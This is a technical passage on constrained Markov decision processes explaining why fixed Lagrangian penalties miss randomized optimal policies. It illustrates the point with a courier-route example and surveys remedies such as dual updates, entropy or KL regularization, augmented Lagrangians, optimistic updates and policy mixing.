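Policies with the same penalized reward lie on a line of slope λ, $V_r = \lambda V_c + \text{constant}$. Maximizing $r - \lambda c$ means sliding this line up as far as possible while it still touches the polygon. It then touches either a single corner or, if it is parallel to an edge, the whole edge, so a point in the interior of an edge is never the only maximizer.

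Suppose the courier also has a medium route, which earns 9 and costs 2, and a back street, which earns 6 and costs 1. The polygon is now a triangle with corners $(0,4)$, $(2,9)$ and $(4,10)$, and the back street at $(1,6)$ lies inside it. The slopes of the upper edges, $5/2$ and $1/2$, are the critical penalties.

| Penalty λ | Route the solver returns | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Fast | 4 | 10 |
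| Between 0.5 and 2.5 | Medium | 2 | 9 |
| Above 2.5 | Slow | 0 | 4 |

With a limit of 1, the best policy is the midpoint of an edge: it tosses a fair coin between the slow and medium routes and earns 6.5. The best deterministic policy within the limit is the back street, which earns 6. It does at least as well as the slow route only if $\lambda \le 2$, and at least as well as the medium route only if $\lambda \ge 3$, so no penalty makes it the maximizer. When the penalty produces no tie, the only feasible policy the solver can return is "always slow", which earns 4. A fixed penalty can therefore lose much more reward than a ban on randomizing would.

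If the limit falls on a corner of the upper boundary, a fixed penalty can recover the optimal policy without randomization. With a limit of 2, the medium route is optimal, and any λ strictly between 0.5 and 2.5 returns it. If the limit drops to 1.9, the optimum falls only from 9 to 8.75, but a fixed penalty that keeps the solver within the limit gives 4.

Most limits do not fall on a corner. When $d$ lies between the lowest achievable cost and the lowest cost of an unconstrained optimum, every constrained-optimal policy has a cost of exactly $d$. Deterministic policies have only finitely many different costs, so the optimum must randomize for all but finitely many values of $d$ in this range. For the courier with four routes, the exceptions are 0 and 2. In a large MDP, the corners may be so close together that the policy at the corner just below the limit earns almost as much reward as the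 optimum. The difference is only $\lambda^*$ times the gap between that policy's cost and $d$.

### The right value without the right policy

No fixed penalty returns the randomized policy, although a well-known theorem seems to imply that one would. The theorem is that constrained MDPs have zero duality gap, meaning that the lowest value of $D(\lambda)$ equals the best reward within the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, relying on a 2019 proof by Paternain and others, describe the mistaken inference. Since the dual function is convex and so easy to minimize, one could supposedly find $\lambda^*$ and solve the constrained problem by giving the reward $r - \lambda^* c$ to a standard solver.

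For the courier with two routes and a limit of 1,

$$D(\lambda) = \max(10 - 4\lambda,\; 4) + \lambda.$$

This falls along $10 - 3\lambda$ until $\lambda = 1.5$ and then rises along $4 + \lambda$. Its minimum is 5.5, which is indeed the reward of the best randomized policy. The calculation has produced the right number using only the two deterministic policies, neither of which earns 5.5 within the limit. The slopes are the limit minus the cost of the maximizing policy, $1 - 4 = -3$ on the left and $1 - 0 = 1$ on the right. The minimum is a kink because the cost jumps there. (If the courier may not randomize, a gap does open up, because the best feasible reward is then 4 while the minimum of $D$ is still 5.5.)

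Zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but it doesn't guarantee that solving the dual yields a constrained-optimal policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that every constrained-optimal policy maximizes the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, but the converse generally fails. If the Lagrangian has only one maximizer at $\lambda^*$, that policy must be the constrained optimum. However, maximizing the Lagrangian at a fixed $\lambda^*$ is an unconstrained MDP, which always has a deterministic maximizer. So whenever the constrained optimum has to randomize, the Lagrangian has several maximizers, and the deterministic ones are not constrained-optimal.

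In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári makes the same objection and adds that the maximizers then include a line segment of occupancy measures. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she plays. She still has to play each move with probability 1/3, because Bob could exploit any other strategy by changing his own.

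In the courier problem, Bob is the adversary who chooses λ. With the limit term included, the Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda) = 4 + 6p - \lambda(4p - 1).$$

At $\lambda = 1.5$, $L$ equals 5.5 for every $p$. If the courier always takes the fast route, the adversary can raise $\lambda$ and push $L = 10 - 3\lambda$ down without bound. If it always takes the slow route, the adversary can lower $\lambda$ to 0, which reduces $L = 4 + \lambda$ to 4. $\lambda$ drops out only at $p = 1/4$, so the adversary gains nothing there by changing it. When the penalty is fixed, the adversary can't respond, so the courier no longer has a reason to prefer $p = 1/4$.

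Picking the right policy from the tied ones is harder in some problems than in others. With one limit and $\lambda^* > 0$, the constrained optima are exactly the tied policies whose cost is $d$. Given a suitable deterministic policy from each side of the jump, one can find such an optimum by adjusting the bias of a coin that chooses between the two. But setting the bias requires the cost and the limit separately, and neither can be recovered from the penalized reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that in general the choice is as hard as the original constrained problem, and they give an example in which every policy ties.

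### The monitoring problem

In that example, an agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it has to go to $R_1$ or $R_2$. From $R_1$ or $R_2$ it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$. Written as a maximization with cost limits, the problem has a reward of 1 for each step in $R_0$ and two separate costs. Each step in $R_1$ adds $-1$ to the first cost, and each step in $R_2$ adds $-1$ to the second. The long-run average of each cost must be at most $-1/3$.

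The shares of time add up to one, so the two requirements leave at most a third for $R_0$. An optimal policy therefore spends exactly a third of its time in each place. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues achieve this with a policy that chooses between the two available actions with equal probability at every step.

With fixed multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the agent collects 1 per step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ per step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ per step in $R_2$. (The limits only subtract a constant.) Since it must leave $R_0$ immediately, it can spend at most half of its time there. The achievable shares for $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ form a trapezoid with corners

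$$\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right),\quad \left(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12\right),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1),$$

where the penalized averages are $(1+\lambda_1)/2$, $(1+\lambda_2)/2$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The target, a third each, lies in the interior of the trapezoid. The table lists the maximizers for $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2$, and the remaining cases follow by swapping $R_1$ and $R_2$.

| Multipliers | Long-run behaviour that maximizes the penalized reward | Result |
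|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_2 < \lambda_1 < 1$ | Alternate between $R_0$ and $R_1$ | No time in $R_2$ |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 < 1$ | Spend half the time in $R_0$ and split the rest in any way | At most a quarter in $R_1$ or in $R_2$ |
| $\lambda_2 < \lambda_1 = 1$ | Anything that avoids $R_2$ | No time in $R_2$ |
| $\lambda_1 > 1$, $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$ | Stay in $R_1$ | No time in $R_2$ |
| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 > 1$ | Avoid $R_0$ | No reward, even if both limits hold |
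| $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ | Anything | All policies tie |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues discuss the open regions and the last row but not the other boundary cases, which also fail. At $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, the agent collects 1 per step wherever it is. Subtracting the constant $\lambda_1/3 + \lambda_2/3 = 2/3$ gives a Lagrangian value of $1/3$, which is the correct optimal value. But every policy attains this value, so knowing the optimal multipliers does not narrow the search.

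From a fixed start state, a stationary policy that solves the problem has to randomize in all three places. Let $x$ be its probability of going from $R_0$ to $R_1$. If each place gets a $1/3$ share of the agent's time, arrivals in $R_1$ from $R_0$ must balance departures, so the agent leaves $R_1$ with probability $x$ and, similarly, leaves $R_2$ with probability $1-x$. The fair coins are the case $x = 1/2$, but any $x$ strictly between 0 and 1 works. If $x = 1$, the agent always goes from $R_0$ to $R_1$ and back, and never leaves $R_2$ if it starts there, so it spends either all or none of its time in $R_2$, depending on the start state. If $x = 0$, the same happens with $R_1$. So $x$ must lie strictly between 0 and 1, which makes the choice in each place random.

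Three randomizing states exceed the usual bound for two limits. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that bound for long-run averages, assuming that every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class. In the monitoring problem, the policy that keeps the agent forever in whichever of $R_1$ and $R_2$ it enters has two recurrent classes. This policy also violates the accessibility assumption of Beutler and Ross, because under it no state is reachable from every other state.

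The linear program still has a corner solution with few positive entries. The case $x = 1$ gives one, with a share of $1/3$ each for moving from $R_0$ to $R_1$, returning from $R_1$, and staying in $R_2$. These shares satisfy every equation in the program and involve no randomization. They describe two separate loops, though, and an agent that starts in one loop never reaches the other. As with the two rooms earlier, the formula that converts shares into a stationary policy fails. (If the start state is itself random and is $R_2$ with probability $1/3$, the deterministic policy does meet both limits on average over runs.)

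The bound holds again with discounting. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent starts in $R_0$, and the required discounted shares are still $1/3$. One optimal stationary policy moves from $R_0$ to $R_1$ with probability $8/9$, moves from $R_1$ back to $R_0$ with probability $7/9$, and never leaves $R_2$. It randomizes in two states, as the bound allows for two limits. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this policy's two probabilities also approach 1, and in the limit the agent never moves to $R_2$.

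### A large enough penalty can still give a feasible policy

With one limit, a fixed penalty can usually keep the agent within it. Suppose some policy $g$ has a cost of $d - \delta$ with $\delta > 0$, and suppose no policy earns more than $V_r(g) + B$. If a policy $\pi$ maximizes the penalized reward, then

$$V_r(\pi) - V_r(g) \ge \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - d + \delta\bigr).$$

The left side is at most $B$. If $\pi$ exceeded the limit, the right side would be greater than $\lambda\delta$, so any $\lambda \ge B/\delta$ rules this out. Beutler and Ross use an argument of this kind to show that the critical penalty is finite, as do Luo and Pappas. For the two-route courier, with the slow route as $g$, the bound is $6/1 = 6$, which is safe but far above the critical value of 1.5.

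A fixed penalty large enough to keep the schedule within the limit gives up some reward. Luo and Pappas warn against using the feasible schedule next to the jump, because the schedules on the two sides can behave very differently and the feasible one may perform poorly. Raising the penalty further never increases the reward. With four routes and a limit of 2.5, a penalty of 1 returns the medium route, which earns 9, close to the optimum of 9.25. A penalty of 3 returns the slow route, which earns 4, even though the medium route was already within the limit.

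Even this assurance can fail when there are several limits. In the monitoring problem, suppose an agent leaves $R_0$ for either place with equal probability, and leaves $R_1$ and $R_2$ with probability $1/4$ at each step. It then spends 40 percent of its time in $R_1$ and 40 percent in $R_2$, which meets both requirements with room to spare. But no deterministic policy meets both from a fixed start state, so if a solver returns only deterministic policies, its policy will violate at least one requirement however large the two multipliers are.

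## What happens when the penalty is adjusted during training

An engineer does not have to keep the penalty fixed. After each episode, or each batch of episodes, a training program can compare the cost with the limit and move the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,\bigl(V_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)\bigr\}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is a policy that maximizes $r - \lambda_k c$, and $\eta > 0$ is a step size. This dual update raises $\lambda$ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The dual function $D$ has slope $d - V_c(\pi_k)$ at $\lambda_k$, so the update is gradient descent on $D$ and searches for the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ without manual tuning. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, the algorithm also does not require the transition probabilities, because it can estimate $V_c(\pi_k)$ from the costs the agent has just incurred.

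The two-route courier example with a limit of 1 uses $\eta = 0.1$ and starts $\lambda$ at 1.45, just below the critical value of 1.5.

| Episode | λ before | Route | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | Fast | 4 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | Slow | 0 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.65 | Slow | 0 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 1.55 | Slow | 0 | 1.45 |

The cycle repeats from episode 5. The courier takes the fast route in a quarter of its episodes, so its average cost is 1 and its average reward is 5.5, the same as under the optimal randomized policy. But none of the policies in the run is optimal. An engineer who stops the program and keeps its current policy gets either "always fast" or "always slow".

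The average cost comes out right because λ keeps a running account of the overruns. Taking the maximum with 0 can only increase λ, so each update satisfies $\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k \ge \eta\,(V_c(\pi_k) - d)$. Adding up $K$ of these inequalities gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} V_c(\pi_k) - d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If $\lambda$ stays bounded, the right side goes to zero. The courier's $\lambda$ never exceeds 1.8, so a run that starts from $\lambda = 0$ has a total overrun of at most 18 units, however long it lasts. The courier incurs 15 of these units in the first five episodes, when it takes the fast route every time.

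Smaller steps don't make the policy settle. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a starting value of 1.495, λ moves to 1.525, 1.515, 1.505 and back to 1.495. λ now stays within 0.025 of $\lambda^*$, but the maximizer still jumps at 1.5, so the courier takes one fast trip and then three slow ones, as before.

### Learning the policy and the multiplier together

Solving a whole MDP after every change in λ is expensive. Primal-dual methods instead take one gradient step on the policy (the primal variable) and one on the multiplier (the dual variable). The courier's Lagrangian is $L(p,\lambda) = 4 + 6p - \lambda(4p-1)$, so the two steps are

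$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,(6 - 4\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(4p - 1),$$

with $p$ confined to the range from 0 to 1. Write $u = p - \tfrac14$ and $v = \lambda - \tfrac32$ for the distances from the optimum. Away from the boundaries, a simultaneous update turns $(u, v)$ into $(u - 4\eta v,\; v + 4\eta u)$, and the new squared distance is $(1 + 16\eta^2)(u^2 + v^2)$. Every step therefore moves the pair further from the optimum. With $\eta = 0.1$ the distance grows by 7.7 percent per step, until $p$ runs into 0 or 1. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair circles the optimum without ever approaching it.

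Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on the monitoring problem, in which the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$. They used 400,000 rollouts of 10 steps each, with a step size of 0.025 for the policy and 0.0025 for the multipliers. The multiplier for $R_1$ rose past its critical value of 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not switch from leaving $R_1$ to staying there until about rollout 390,000. The gradient steps took about 8,000 rollouts to turn one nearly deterministic policy into another, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime.

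In a comparison run, the agent had learned a maximizing policy for every λ beforehand and only updated λ while acting. The multiplier crossed 1 and the policy switched in the same rollout, number 989 of 1,000. The lag between these two events in the primal-dual run made the multiplier overshoot further and the temporary violations larger. Both runs met the requirements on average over time, but stopping either one at a given rollout would not reliably give a nearly optimal policy.

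Such swings also occur with larger models. Szepesvári cites Bohez and colleagues (2019), who combined the Lagrangian with neural networks for robot control and found that the algorithm could be highly unstable. They normalized the multipliers and also trained one network for many limits at once by giving it the limits as inputs, which reduced the oscillations.

Ding and colleagues object that the usual guarantees can hold while individual policies repeatedly exceed the limit, because those guarantees cover only the average reward and cost over a run, or a policy drawn at random from it. For a safety-critical system, they want a guarantee for the last iterate, the single policy that the algorithm holds when it stops.

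### Which variable should move slowly

One proposed remedy is to update the policy and the multiplier at very different speeds. In a two-timescale method, the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one tends to zero, so the fast variable nearly settles before the slow one moves noticeably. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári argues that only the slow variable converges to its optimal value, and that most papers on constrained MDPs make the wrong variable slow.

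If the multiplier changes much faster than the policy, it stays close to the λ that minimizes $L(\pi,\lambda)$ for the current policy, and the policy slowly climbs the function $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda)$, whose maximizers are the constrained optima. By Danskin's theorem, a gradient step on the policy can ignore the policy's effect on λ. At a minimizing λ in the interior of its range, the derivative of $L$ with respect to λ is zero, so a small change in λ has no first-order effect on $L$. If the policy changes much faster instead, it stays close to a maximizer of $r - \lambda c$ for the current λ, which is typically deterministic. The multiplier then converges to $\lambda^*$, while the policy jumps from one side of the limit to the other, as in the courier's table.

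Szepesvári's simulation has one state and two actions. If $x$ is the probability of the first action, the reward is $-x$ and the constraint is $x \ge 1/2$, so the optimum is $x = 1/2$. When he used step sizes of $1/k$ for $x$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the penalty λ, $x$ converged to 1/2, but slowly and with swings he found worrying in such a simple problem. When he swapped the step sizes, λ converged but $x$ kept swinging between its extremes.

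The courier's equations show where the asymmetry comes from. Let the policy move at ε times the speed of the multiplier, and take infinitely small steps. As long as neither variable hits a boundary, the quantity

$$\left(p - \tfrac14\right)^2 + \varepsilon\left(\lambda - \tfrac32\right)^2$$

stays constant, so $p$ swings $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times as far as λ. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and λ swings by 0.5 to either side, $p$ swings by only 0.05. If $\varepsilon = 100$, $p$ swings ten times as far as λ. A constant ratio never brings the swings to zero, which is why the ratio itself has to shrink during the run.

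Szepesvári gives a motivation for this proposal but no proof. He notes that the Lagrangian of a constrained MDP does not satisfy the conditions of Danskin's theorem. For the courier, the minimizing λ is 0 when $p < 1/4$, and no finite λ minimizes when $p > 1/4$. He had not seen a complete analysis, and he lists the proof as an open problem. His simulation has no noise, and its larger step size, $1/\sqrt{k}$, does not meet his requirement for the noisy case that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The closest result he cites, by Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), bounds how fast this type of method approaches a local optimum.

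In his 2005 paper *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Vivek Borkar updates the multiplier on the slow timescale and argues that it converges to its optimal value. Szepesvári objects only to a remark after Theorem 4.1, which suggests that the policy also converges to a constrained optimum. None of the comments under his post disputes this objection. He finds the same choice of speeds in later papers by Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012) and by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2019), and suggests that the reason is practical, since a slow multiplier lets one use any existing MDP algorithm for the policy and simplifies the analysis.

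The courier example supports the objection, since updating the multiplier slowly is the same as running the dual update with a small step. But the objection depends on the maximizer jumping at $\lambda^*$. If every $\lambda$ had a single maximizer that changed continuously with $\lambda$, a quickly updated policy would converge along with the multiplier.

### Adding an entropy bonus

Entropy regularization has this effect. It adds to the reward a bonus of τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, where the temperature $\tau > 0$ sets the size of the bonus. For the courier, the penalized objective becomes

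$$4 + (6 - 4\lambda)\,p + \tau\bigl[-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

The bracket is strictly concave and infinitely steep at both ends, so for every λ there is exactly one maximizer, and it lies strictly between 0 and 1:

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6-4\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

The bonus also rounds off the kink in the dual function, which is now $4 + \lambda + \tau \ln\bigl(1 + e^{(6-4\lambda)/\tau}\bigr)$.

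Setting $p(\lambda) = 1/4$ gives $\lambda = 1.5 + \tfrac{\ln 3}{4}\tau \approx 1.5 + 0.275\,\tau$. At this fixed multiplier, a solver for the regularized problem returns exactly the optimal randomized policy. The right λ still depends on the limit. Near the optimum, a small error in λ changes $p$ by $0.75/\tau$ times as much, so λ must be very accurate when the temperature is low. At $\tau = 0.1$ the right value is about 1.527, and lowering it by 0.05 raises the probability of the fast route from 0.25 to 0.71 and the expected cost to 2.84.

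The dual update can find the right value of λ if its steps are small enough. With $\tau = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.02$ and λ starting at 1.45, the probability of the fast route goes from 0.88 to 0.50, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.26. Near the optimum, each update multiplies the remaining error in λ by $1 - 3\eta/\tau$, so η must be smaller than $2\tau/3$, or about 0.067 here, for the error to shrink. The earlier step of 0.1 would still overshoot. A lower temperature therefore requires smaller steps and a longer run.

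The bonus does not reduce the courier's reward when there are two routes and one limit, because the limit alone determines $p$, but it does when there are more choices. In the problem with four routes, the best policy under a limit of 1 takes the slow and medium routes with probability 0.5 each and earns 6.5. At $\tau = 0.5$, the regularized courier takes each of these routes with probability 0.42 and the back street with probability 0.16, and earns 6.42. At $\tau = 0.1$, the probability of taking the back street drops to about 0.003, and the courier earns about 0.002 less than under the best policy.

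In an MDP with many states the same thing happens everywhere, including in states where one action is clearly best. The bonus counts future entropy too, so the agent may also go out of its way to reach states where it can randomize cheaply. To bound the loss, let $\pi_\tau$ maximize the reward plus bonus within the limit, and let $H(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of entropies. Since the constrained optimum $\pi^*$ is also within the limit,

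$$V_r(\pi_\tau) + \tau H(\pi_\tau) \;\ge\; V_r(\pi^*) + \tau H(\pi^*).$$

With $|A|$ actions per state, $H$ lies between 0 and $\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most $\tau \ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$. For two actions, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is about 6.9 units of discounted reward. The temperature has to be low enough to keep the loss small but high enough to stop the policy from changing too sharply with λ.

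*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out this trade-off in general. Its algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$ plus an entropy bonus and updating λ with a dual step. A small quadratic term in λ, with weight μ, stabilizes the dual steps. At the end, the algorithm freezes λ and solves the regularized MDP again. The user deploys this solution, which therefore comes from an ordinary fixed penalty with an entropy bonus.

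The deployed policy's error grows in proportion to the error in λ divided by τ, as in the courier problem. The bonus adds a reward loss of order τ, and the quadratic term adds a constraint violation of order μ. For a target error of ε, Lu and colleagues set τ and μ proportional to ε, so λ has to be accurate to order $\varepsilon^2$.

In the basic version, an inner loop solves the regularized MDP almost exactly after each dual step. A simpler version makes only one policy update per dual step. This is enough because the dual steps are so small that the best policy hardly changes between them, and a policy that starts close to it stays close. The multiplier is therefore the slow variable, the arrangement that Szepesvári criticizes. It works here because the regularized problem has a unique maximizer that moves continuously with λ.

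Trainers fine-tuning a language model often maximize a reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, which measures how far the new output probabilities have moved from the old ones. The entropy bonus is the special case of a uniform reference. If we treat a whole response $y$ to a prompt as a single action, the unique optimal policy for a fixed penalty λ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\tau}$. The expected cost then falls continuously as λ rises, so if it starts above the limit and ends below it, some fixed λ meets the limit exactly. If the courier's reference policy took the fast route with probability 0.1 instead, that λ would be $1.5 - 0.275\,\tau$. The resulting policy is optimal for the reward minus the KL term, which is what the trainer wants if staying close to the reference model is part of the goal. When the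 temperature τ is low, the cost can still change almost as abruptly as it does without the KL term.

### Penalizing the expected cost

A penalty can also single out the right policy without rewarding randomness, if it applies to the expected cost of the whole policy. The simplest example charges $M$ for each unit by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, and nothing below it:

$$V_r(\pi) - M \max\{0,\, V_c(\pi) - d\}.$$

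For the courier, this objective equals $4 + 6p$ up to $p = 1/4$ and $4 + 6p - M(4p - 1)$ beyond. For any $M > 1.5$, it rises until $p = 1/4$ and then falls, so the optimal policy is the only maximizer and $M$ does not need fine tuning. With $M = 2$ the maximizer is $p = 1/4$, whereas an ordinary fixed penalty of 2 on every unit of cost makes the courier always take the slow route. In optimization, this is called an exact penalty. Its drawback is that the objective has a kink at the limit, and gradient steps of constant size keep jumping back and forth across it.

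The augmented Lagrangian is smoother. It subtracts a squared term from the ordinary Lagrangian. With $x = V_c(\pi) - d$ for the expected overrun and a penalty parameter $\beta > 0$, it is

$$L^\beta(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda x - \frac{\beta}{2}\,x^2 \qquad \text{for } x \ge -\lambda/\beta.$$

Below $x = -\lambda/\beta$, the last two terms keep the value they have at that point, so a policy gains nothing more by using even less of the limit. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the courier's ordinary Lagrangian is 5.5 for every $p$. With $\beta = 1$ the augmented one is

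$$5.5 - \tfrac12\,(4p-1)^2,$$

and $p = 1/4$ is its only maximizer.

The same argument applies to any discounted problem with one limit and $\lambda^* > 0$. At $\lambda^*$, no policy's ordinary Lagrangian exceeds $V^*$, the best reward within the limit. The squared term lowers the value of every policy whose cost differs from $d$, so the maximizers are exactly the constrained optima. In the monitoring problem, where all policies tie at $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, both squared terms are zero only if the agent spends a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$.

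A per-step charge cannot single out a randomized policy, because the expected return remains linear in the occupancy measure and some deterministic policy always maximizes it. Squaring each episode's deviation from the limit does not help. The courier's fast trip would incur a charge of $(4-1)^2 = 9$ and its slow trip a charge of $(0-1)^2 = 1$. If the courier takes the fast trip with probability $p$, the expected charge is $1 + 8p$, which is still linear in $p$. The augmented Lagrangian averages over trips before squaring, so its penalty is proportional to $(4p-1)^2$. This is zero at $p = 1/4$, even though neither trip meets the limit exactly. No charge based on a single trip can reproduce this, because $p$ cannot be determined from one trip.

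The penalty therefore has to change with the policy. Lu and colleagues, in their augmented Lagrangian paper of May 2026, show that its gradient is that of an ordinary MDP with the reward

$$r - \max\{0,\; \lambda + \beta x\}\, c.$$

With $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a courier at $p = 0.3$ has an expected overrun of 0.2 and faces a penalty of 1.7 per unit of cost, which makes the slow route better. At $p = 0.2$ the penalty falls to 1.3, and the fast route is better. The penalty thus responds to the policy as the adversary in the Lagrangian game would. The Bellman equation assumes a fixed reward, so an ordinary dynamic-programming solver no longer applies directly, and Lu and colleagues use a policy-gradient method instead.

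Errors in λ matter much less than with an entropy bonus. The courier's maximizer is $p = \tfrac14 + (1.5 - \lambda)/(4\beta)$ for λ close to 1.5, so with $\beta = 1$, lowering λ from 1.5 by 0.05 raises $p$ only from 0.25 to 0.2625. Lu and colleagues update the multiplier with a step of $\beta/2$, which halves the courier's remaining error each time. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with $\beta = 1$, the maximizers are about 0.63, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.30. A larger β reduces the first error further, but Lu and colleagues warn that too large a value makes the problem ill-conditioned and hard to solve with gradient methods. As β goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary Lagrangian again, with its ties.

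### Optimistic updates

An optimistic method leaves the Lagrangian unchanged and changes the gradient step. At each update, it uses the last two gradients, $g_{t-1}$ and $g_t$, to predict the next one as $2g_t - g_{t-1}$, and moves along that prediction. When two players' gradients keep turning, as the courier's do, this correction points the step inward.

With $\eta = 0.1$, each ordinary simultaneous step increased the courier's distance from the optimum by 7.7 percent. With optimistic steps of the same size, and away from the boundaries, the pair $(u, v)$ follows a linear recurrence whose slowest component shrinks to $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$ of its previous size at each step. The policy and the multiplier therefore spiral into $(1/4,\, 1.5)$ without any bonus or squared term.

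Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) brought this idea to constrained MDPs in ReLOAD, an algorithm that works on occupancy measures. Lu and colleagues credit it with last-iterate convergence but note that the guarantee has no explicit rate and that the method takes more computation than solving the linear program directly. At the same time, Ding and colleagues developed a version that updates the policy itself and proved a convergence rate for it. Their proof is more complicated than one for the courier example would be, because in an MDP with several states the policy affects which states the agent visits, so the Lagrangian is not concave in the policy. One also cannot treat each state as a separate small game, because the optimal policy depends on the starting distribution.

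### Assumptions and rates

The table gives the number of policy updates after which the last policy is within ε of the optimal reward and exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. Where an inner loop makes several gradient evaluations per dual step, the table counts those evaluations instead. It omits constants and, in the polynomial rates, logarithmic factors. "Strictly feasible" means some policy has a cost below the limit (the Slater condition), and "full-support start" means every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

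| Method | Source | Updates | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus with a quadratic term in λ | Ding and colleagues | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | Strictly feasible |
| Optimistic updates | Ding and colleagues | $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ | Strictly feasible; full-support start; all optimal policies visit states equally often |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | Full-support start |
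| Entropy bonus, near-exact inner loop | Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Strictly feasible |
| Entropy bonus, one policy update per dual step | Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | $1/\varepsilon^5$, or $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ from a good initial policy | Strictly feasible |

Reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many updates at a rate of $1/\varepsilon^6$, about 3,200 times as many at $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, and 100 times as many at $1/\varepsilon^2$. The October paper also covers the cases in between, where the exponent is $2 + 3/2^K$ with $K$ policy updates per dual step and a good initial policy. Two updates per dual step give an exponent of 2.75.

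The optimistic method has by far the best rate in ε, but its constant depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues note that this constant may be unbounded. The full-support condition is also a serious restriction, because it excludes any agent that always starts in the same state of a larger MDP, as in the monitoring problem with a fixed start. The bound in the May paper also gets much worse as the smallest starting probability shrinks, which Lu and colleagues call its main limitation for finite problems.

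The papers disagree about the first row. The October comparison lists a full-support start among the conditions for the regularized method of Ding and colleagues, but their corollary assumes only strict feasibility, and they say explicitly that they do not need an exploratory start. It also lists the result as covering a single limit. Ding and colleagues write it for one limit but claim that it extends readily to several. Their method also requires every action to keep a small minimum probability, which nobody disputes.

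An error of ε in the cost may still put the last policy slightly over the limit. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues train against a limit lowered by a small margin. They prove that, if ε is small enough, a suitable margin keeps the last policy within the original limit and its reward within ε of the optimum.

In the experiment, all methods used a step size of 0.1. The plain primal-dual method oscillated and ended with a policy that broke the limit. The optimistic method hardly oscillated and earned the highest reward. The entropy-regularized method, at $\tau = 0.08$, oscillated at first and then settled at a slightly lower reward than the optimistic method. A fourth method, which sets λ with a feedback controller like those used in thermostats, also avoided oscillation but earned far less reward.

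Lu and colleagues compared several methods on a small grid world with a cost limit. The augmented Lagrangian and the regularized method of Ding and colleagues approached the optimum without noticeable oscillation. ReLOAD reached it after rapid early swings, and a regularized method by Müller and colleagues (2024) did not reach it. For each method, Lu and colleagues searched over settings and reported the one that ended closest to the optimum among those that exceeded the limit by at most 0.001. The comparison therefore shows how each method performs when well tuned, but gives less information about how much tuning it needs.

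When a policy with 60 features replaced the table of action probabilities, the augmented Lagrangian still converged reliably, while ReLOAD and the regularized method performed poorly. PPO-Lag, a widely used primal-dual method with no last-iterate guarantee, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian. The two also performed about equally well on larger simulated robot-control tasks with neural networks, where none of the convergence rates in the table applies.

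## Mixing deterministic policies

No fixed penalty returns the randomized optimum, but an ordinary solver can still supply the policies from which to build it. With one limit, an engineer runs the solver at different penalties until the cost jumps across $d$ at $\lambda^*$. The engineer keeps one maximizing policy from each side of the jump, $g_1$ with a cost $K_1$ above $d$ and $g_2$ with a cost $K_2$ below it, and solves

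$$qK_1 + (1-q)K_2 = d, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{d-K_2}{K_1-K_2}.$$

At the start of each episode, the agent picks $g_1$ with probability $q$ and $g_2$ otherwise, and follows the chosen policy to the end. For the courier with two routes, $K_1 = 4$, $K_2 = 0$ and $d = 1$, so $q = 1/4$.

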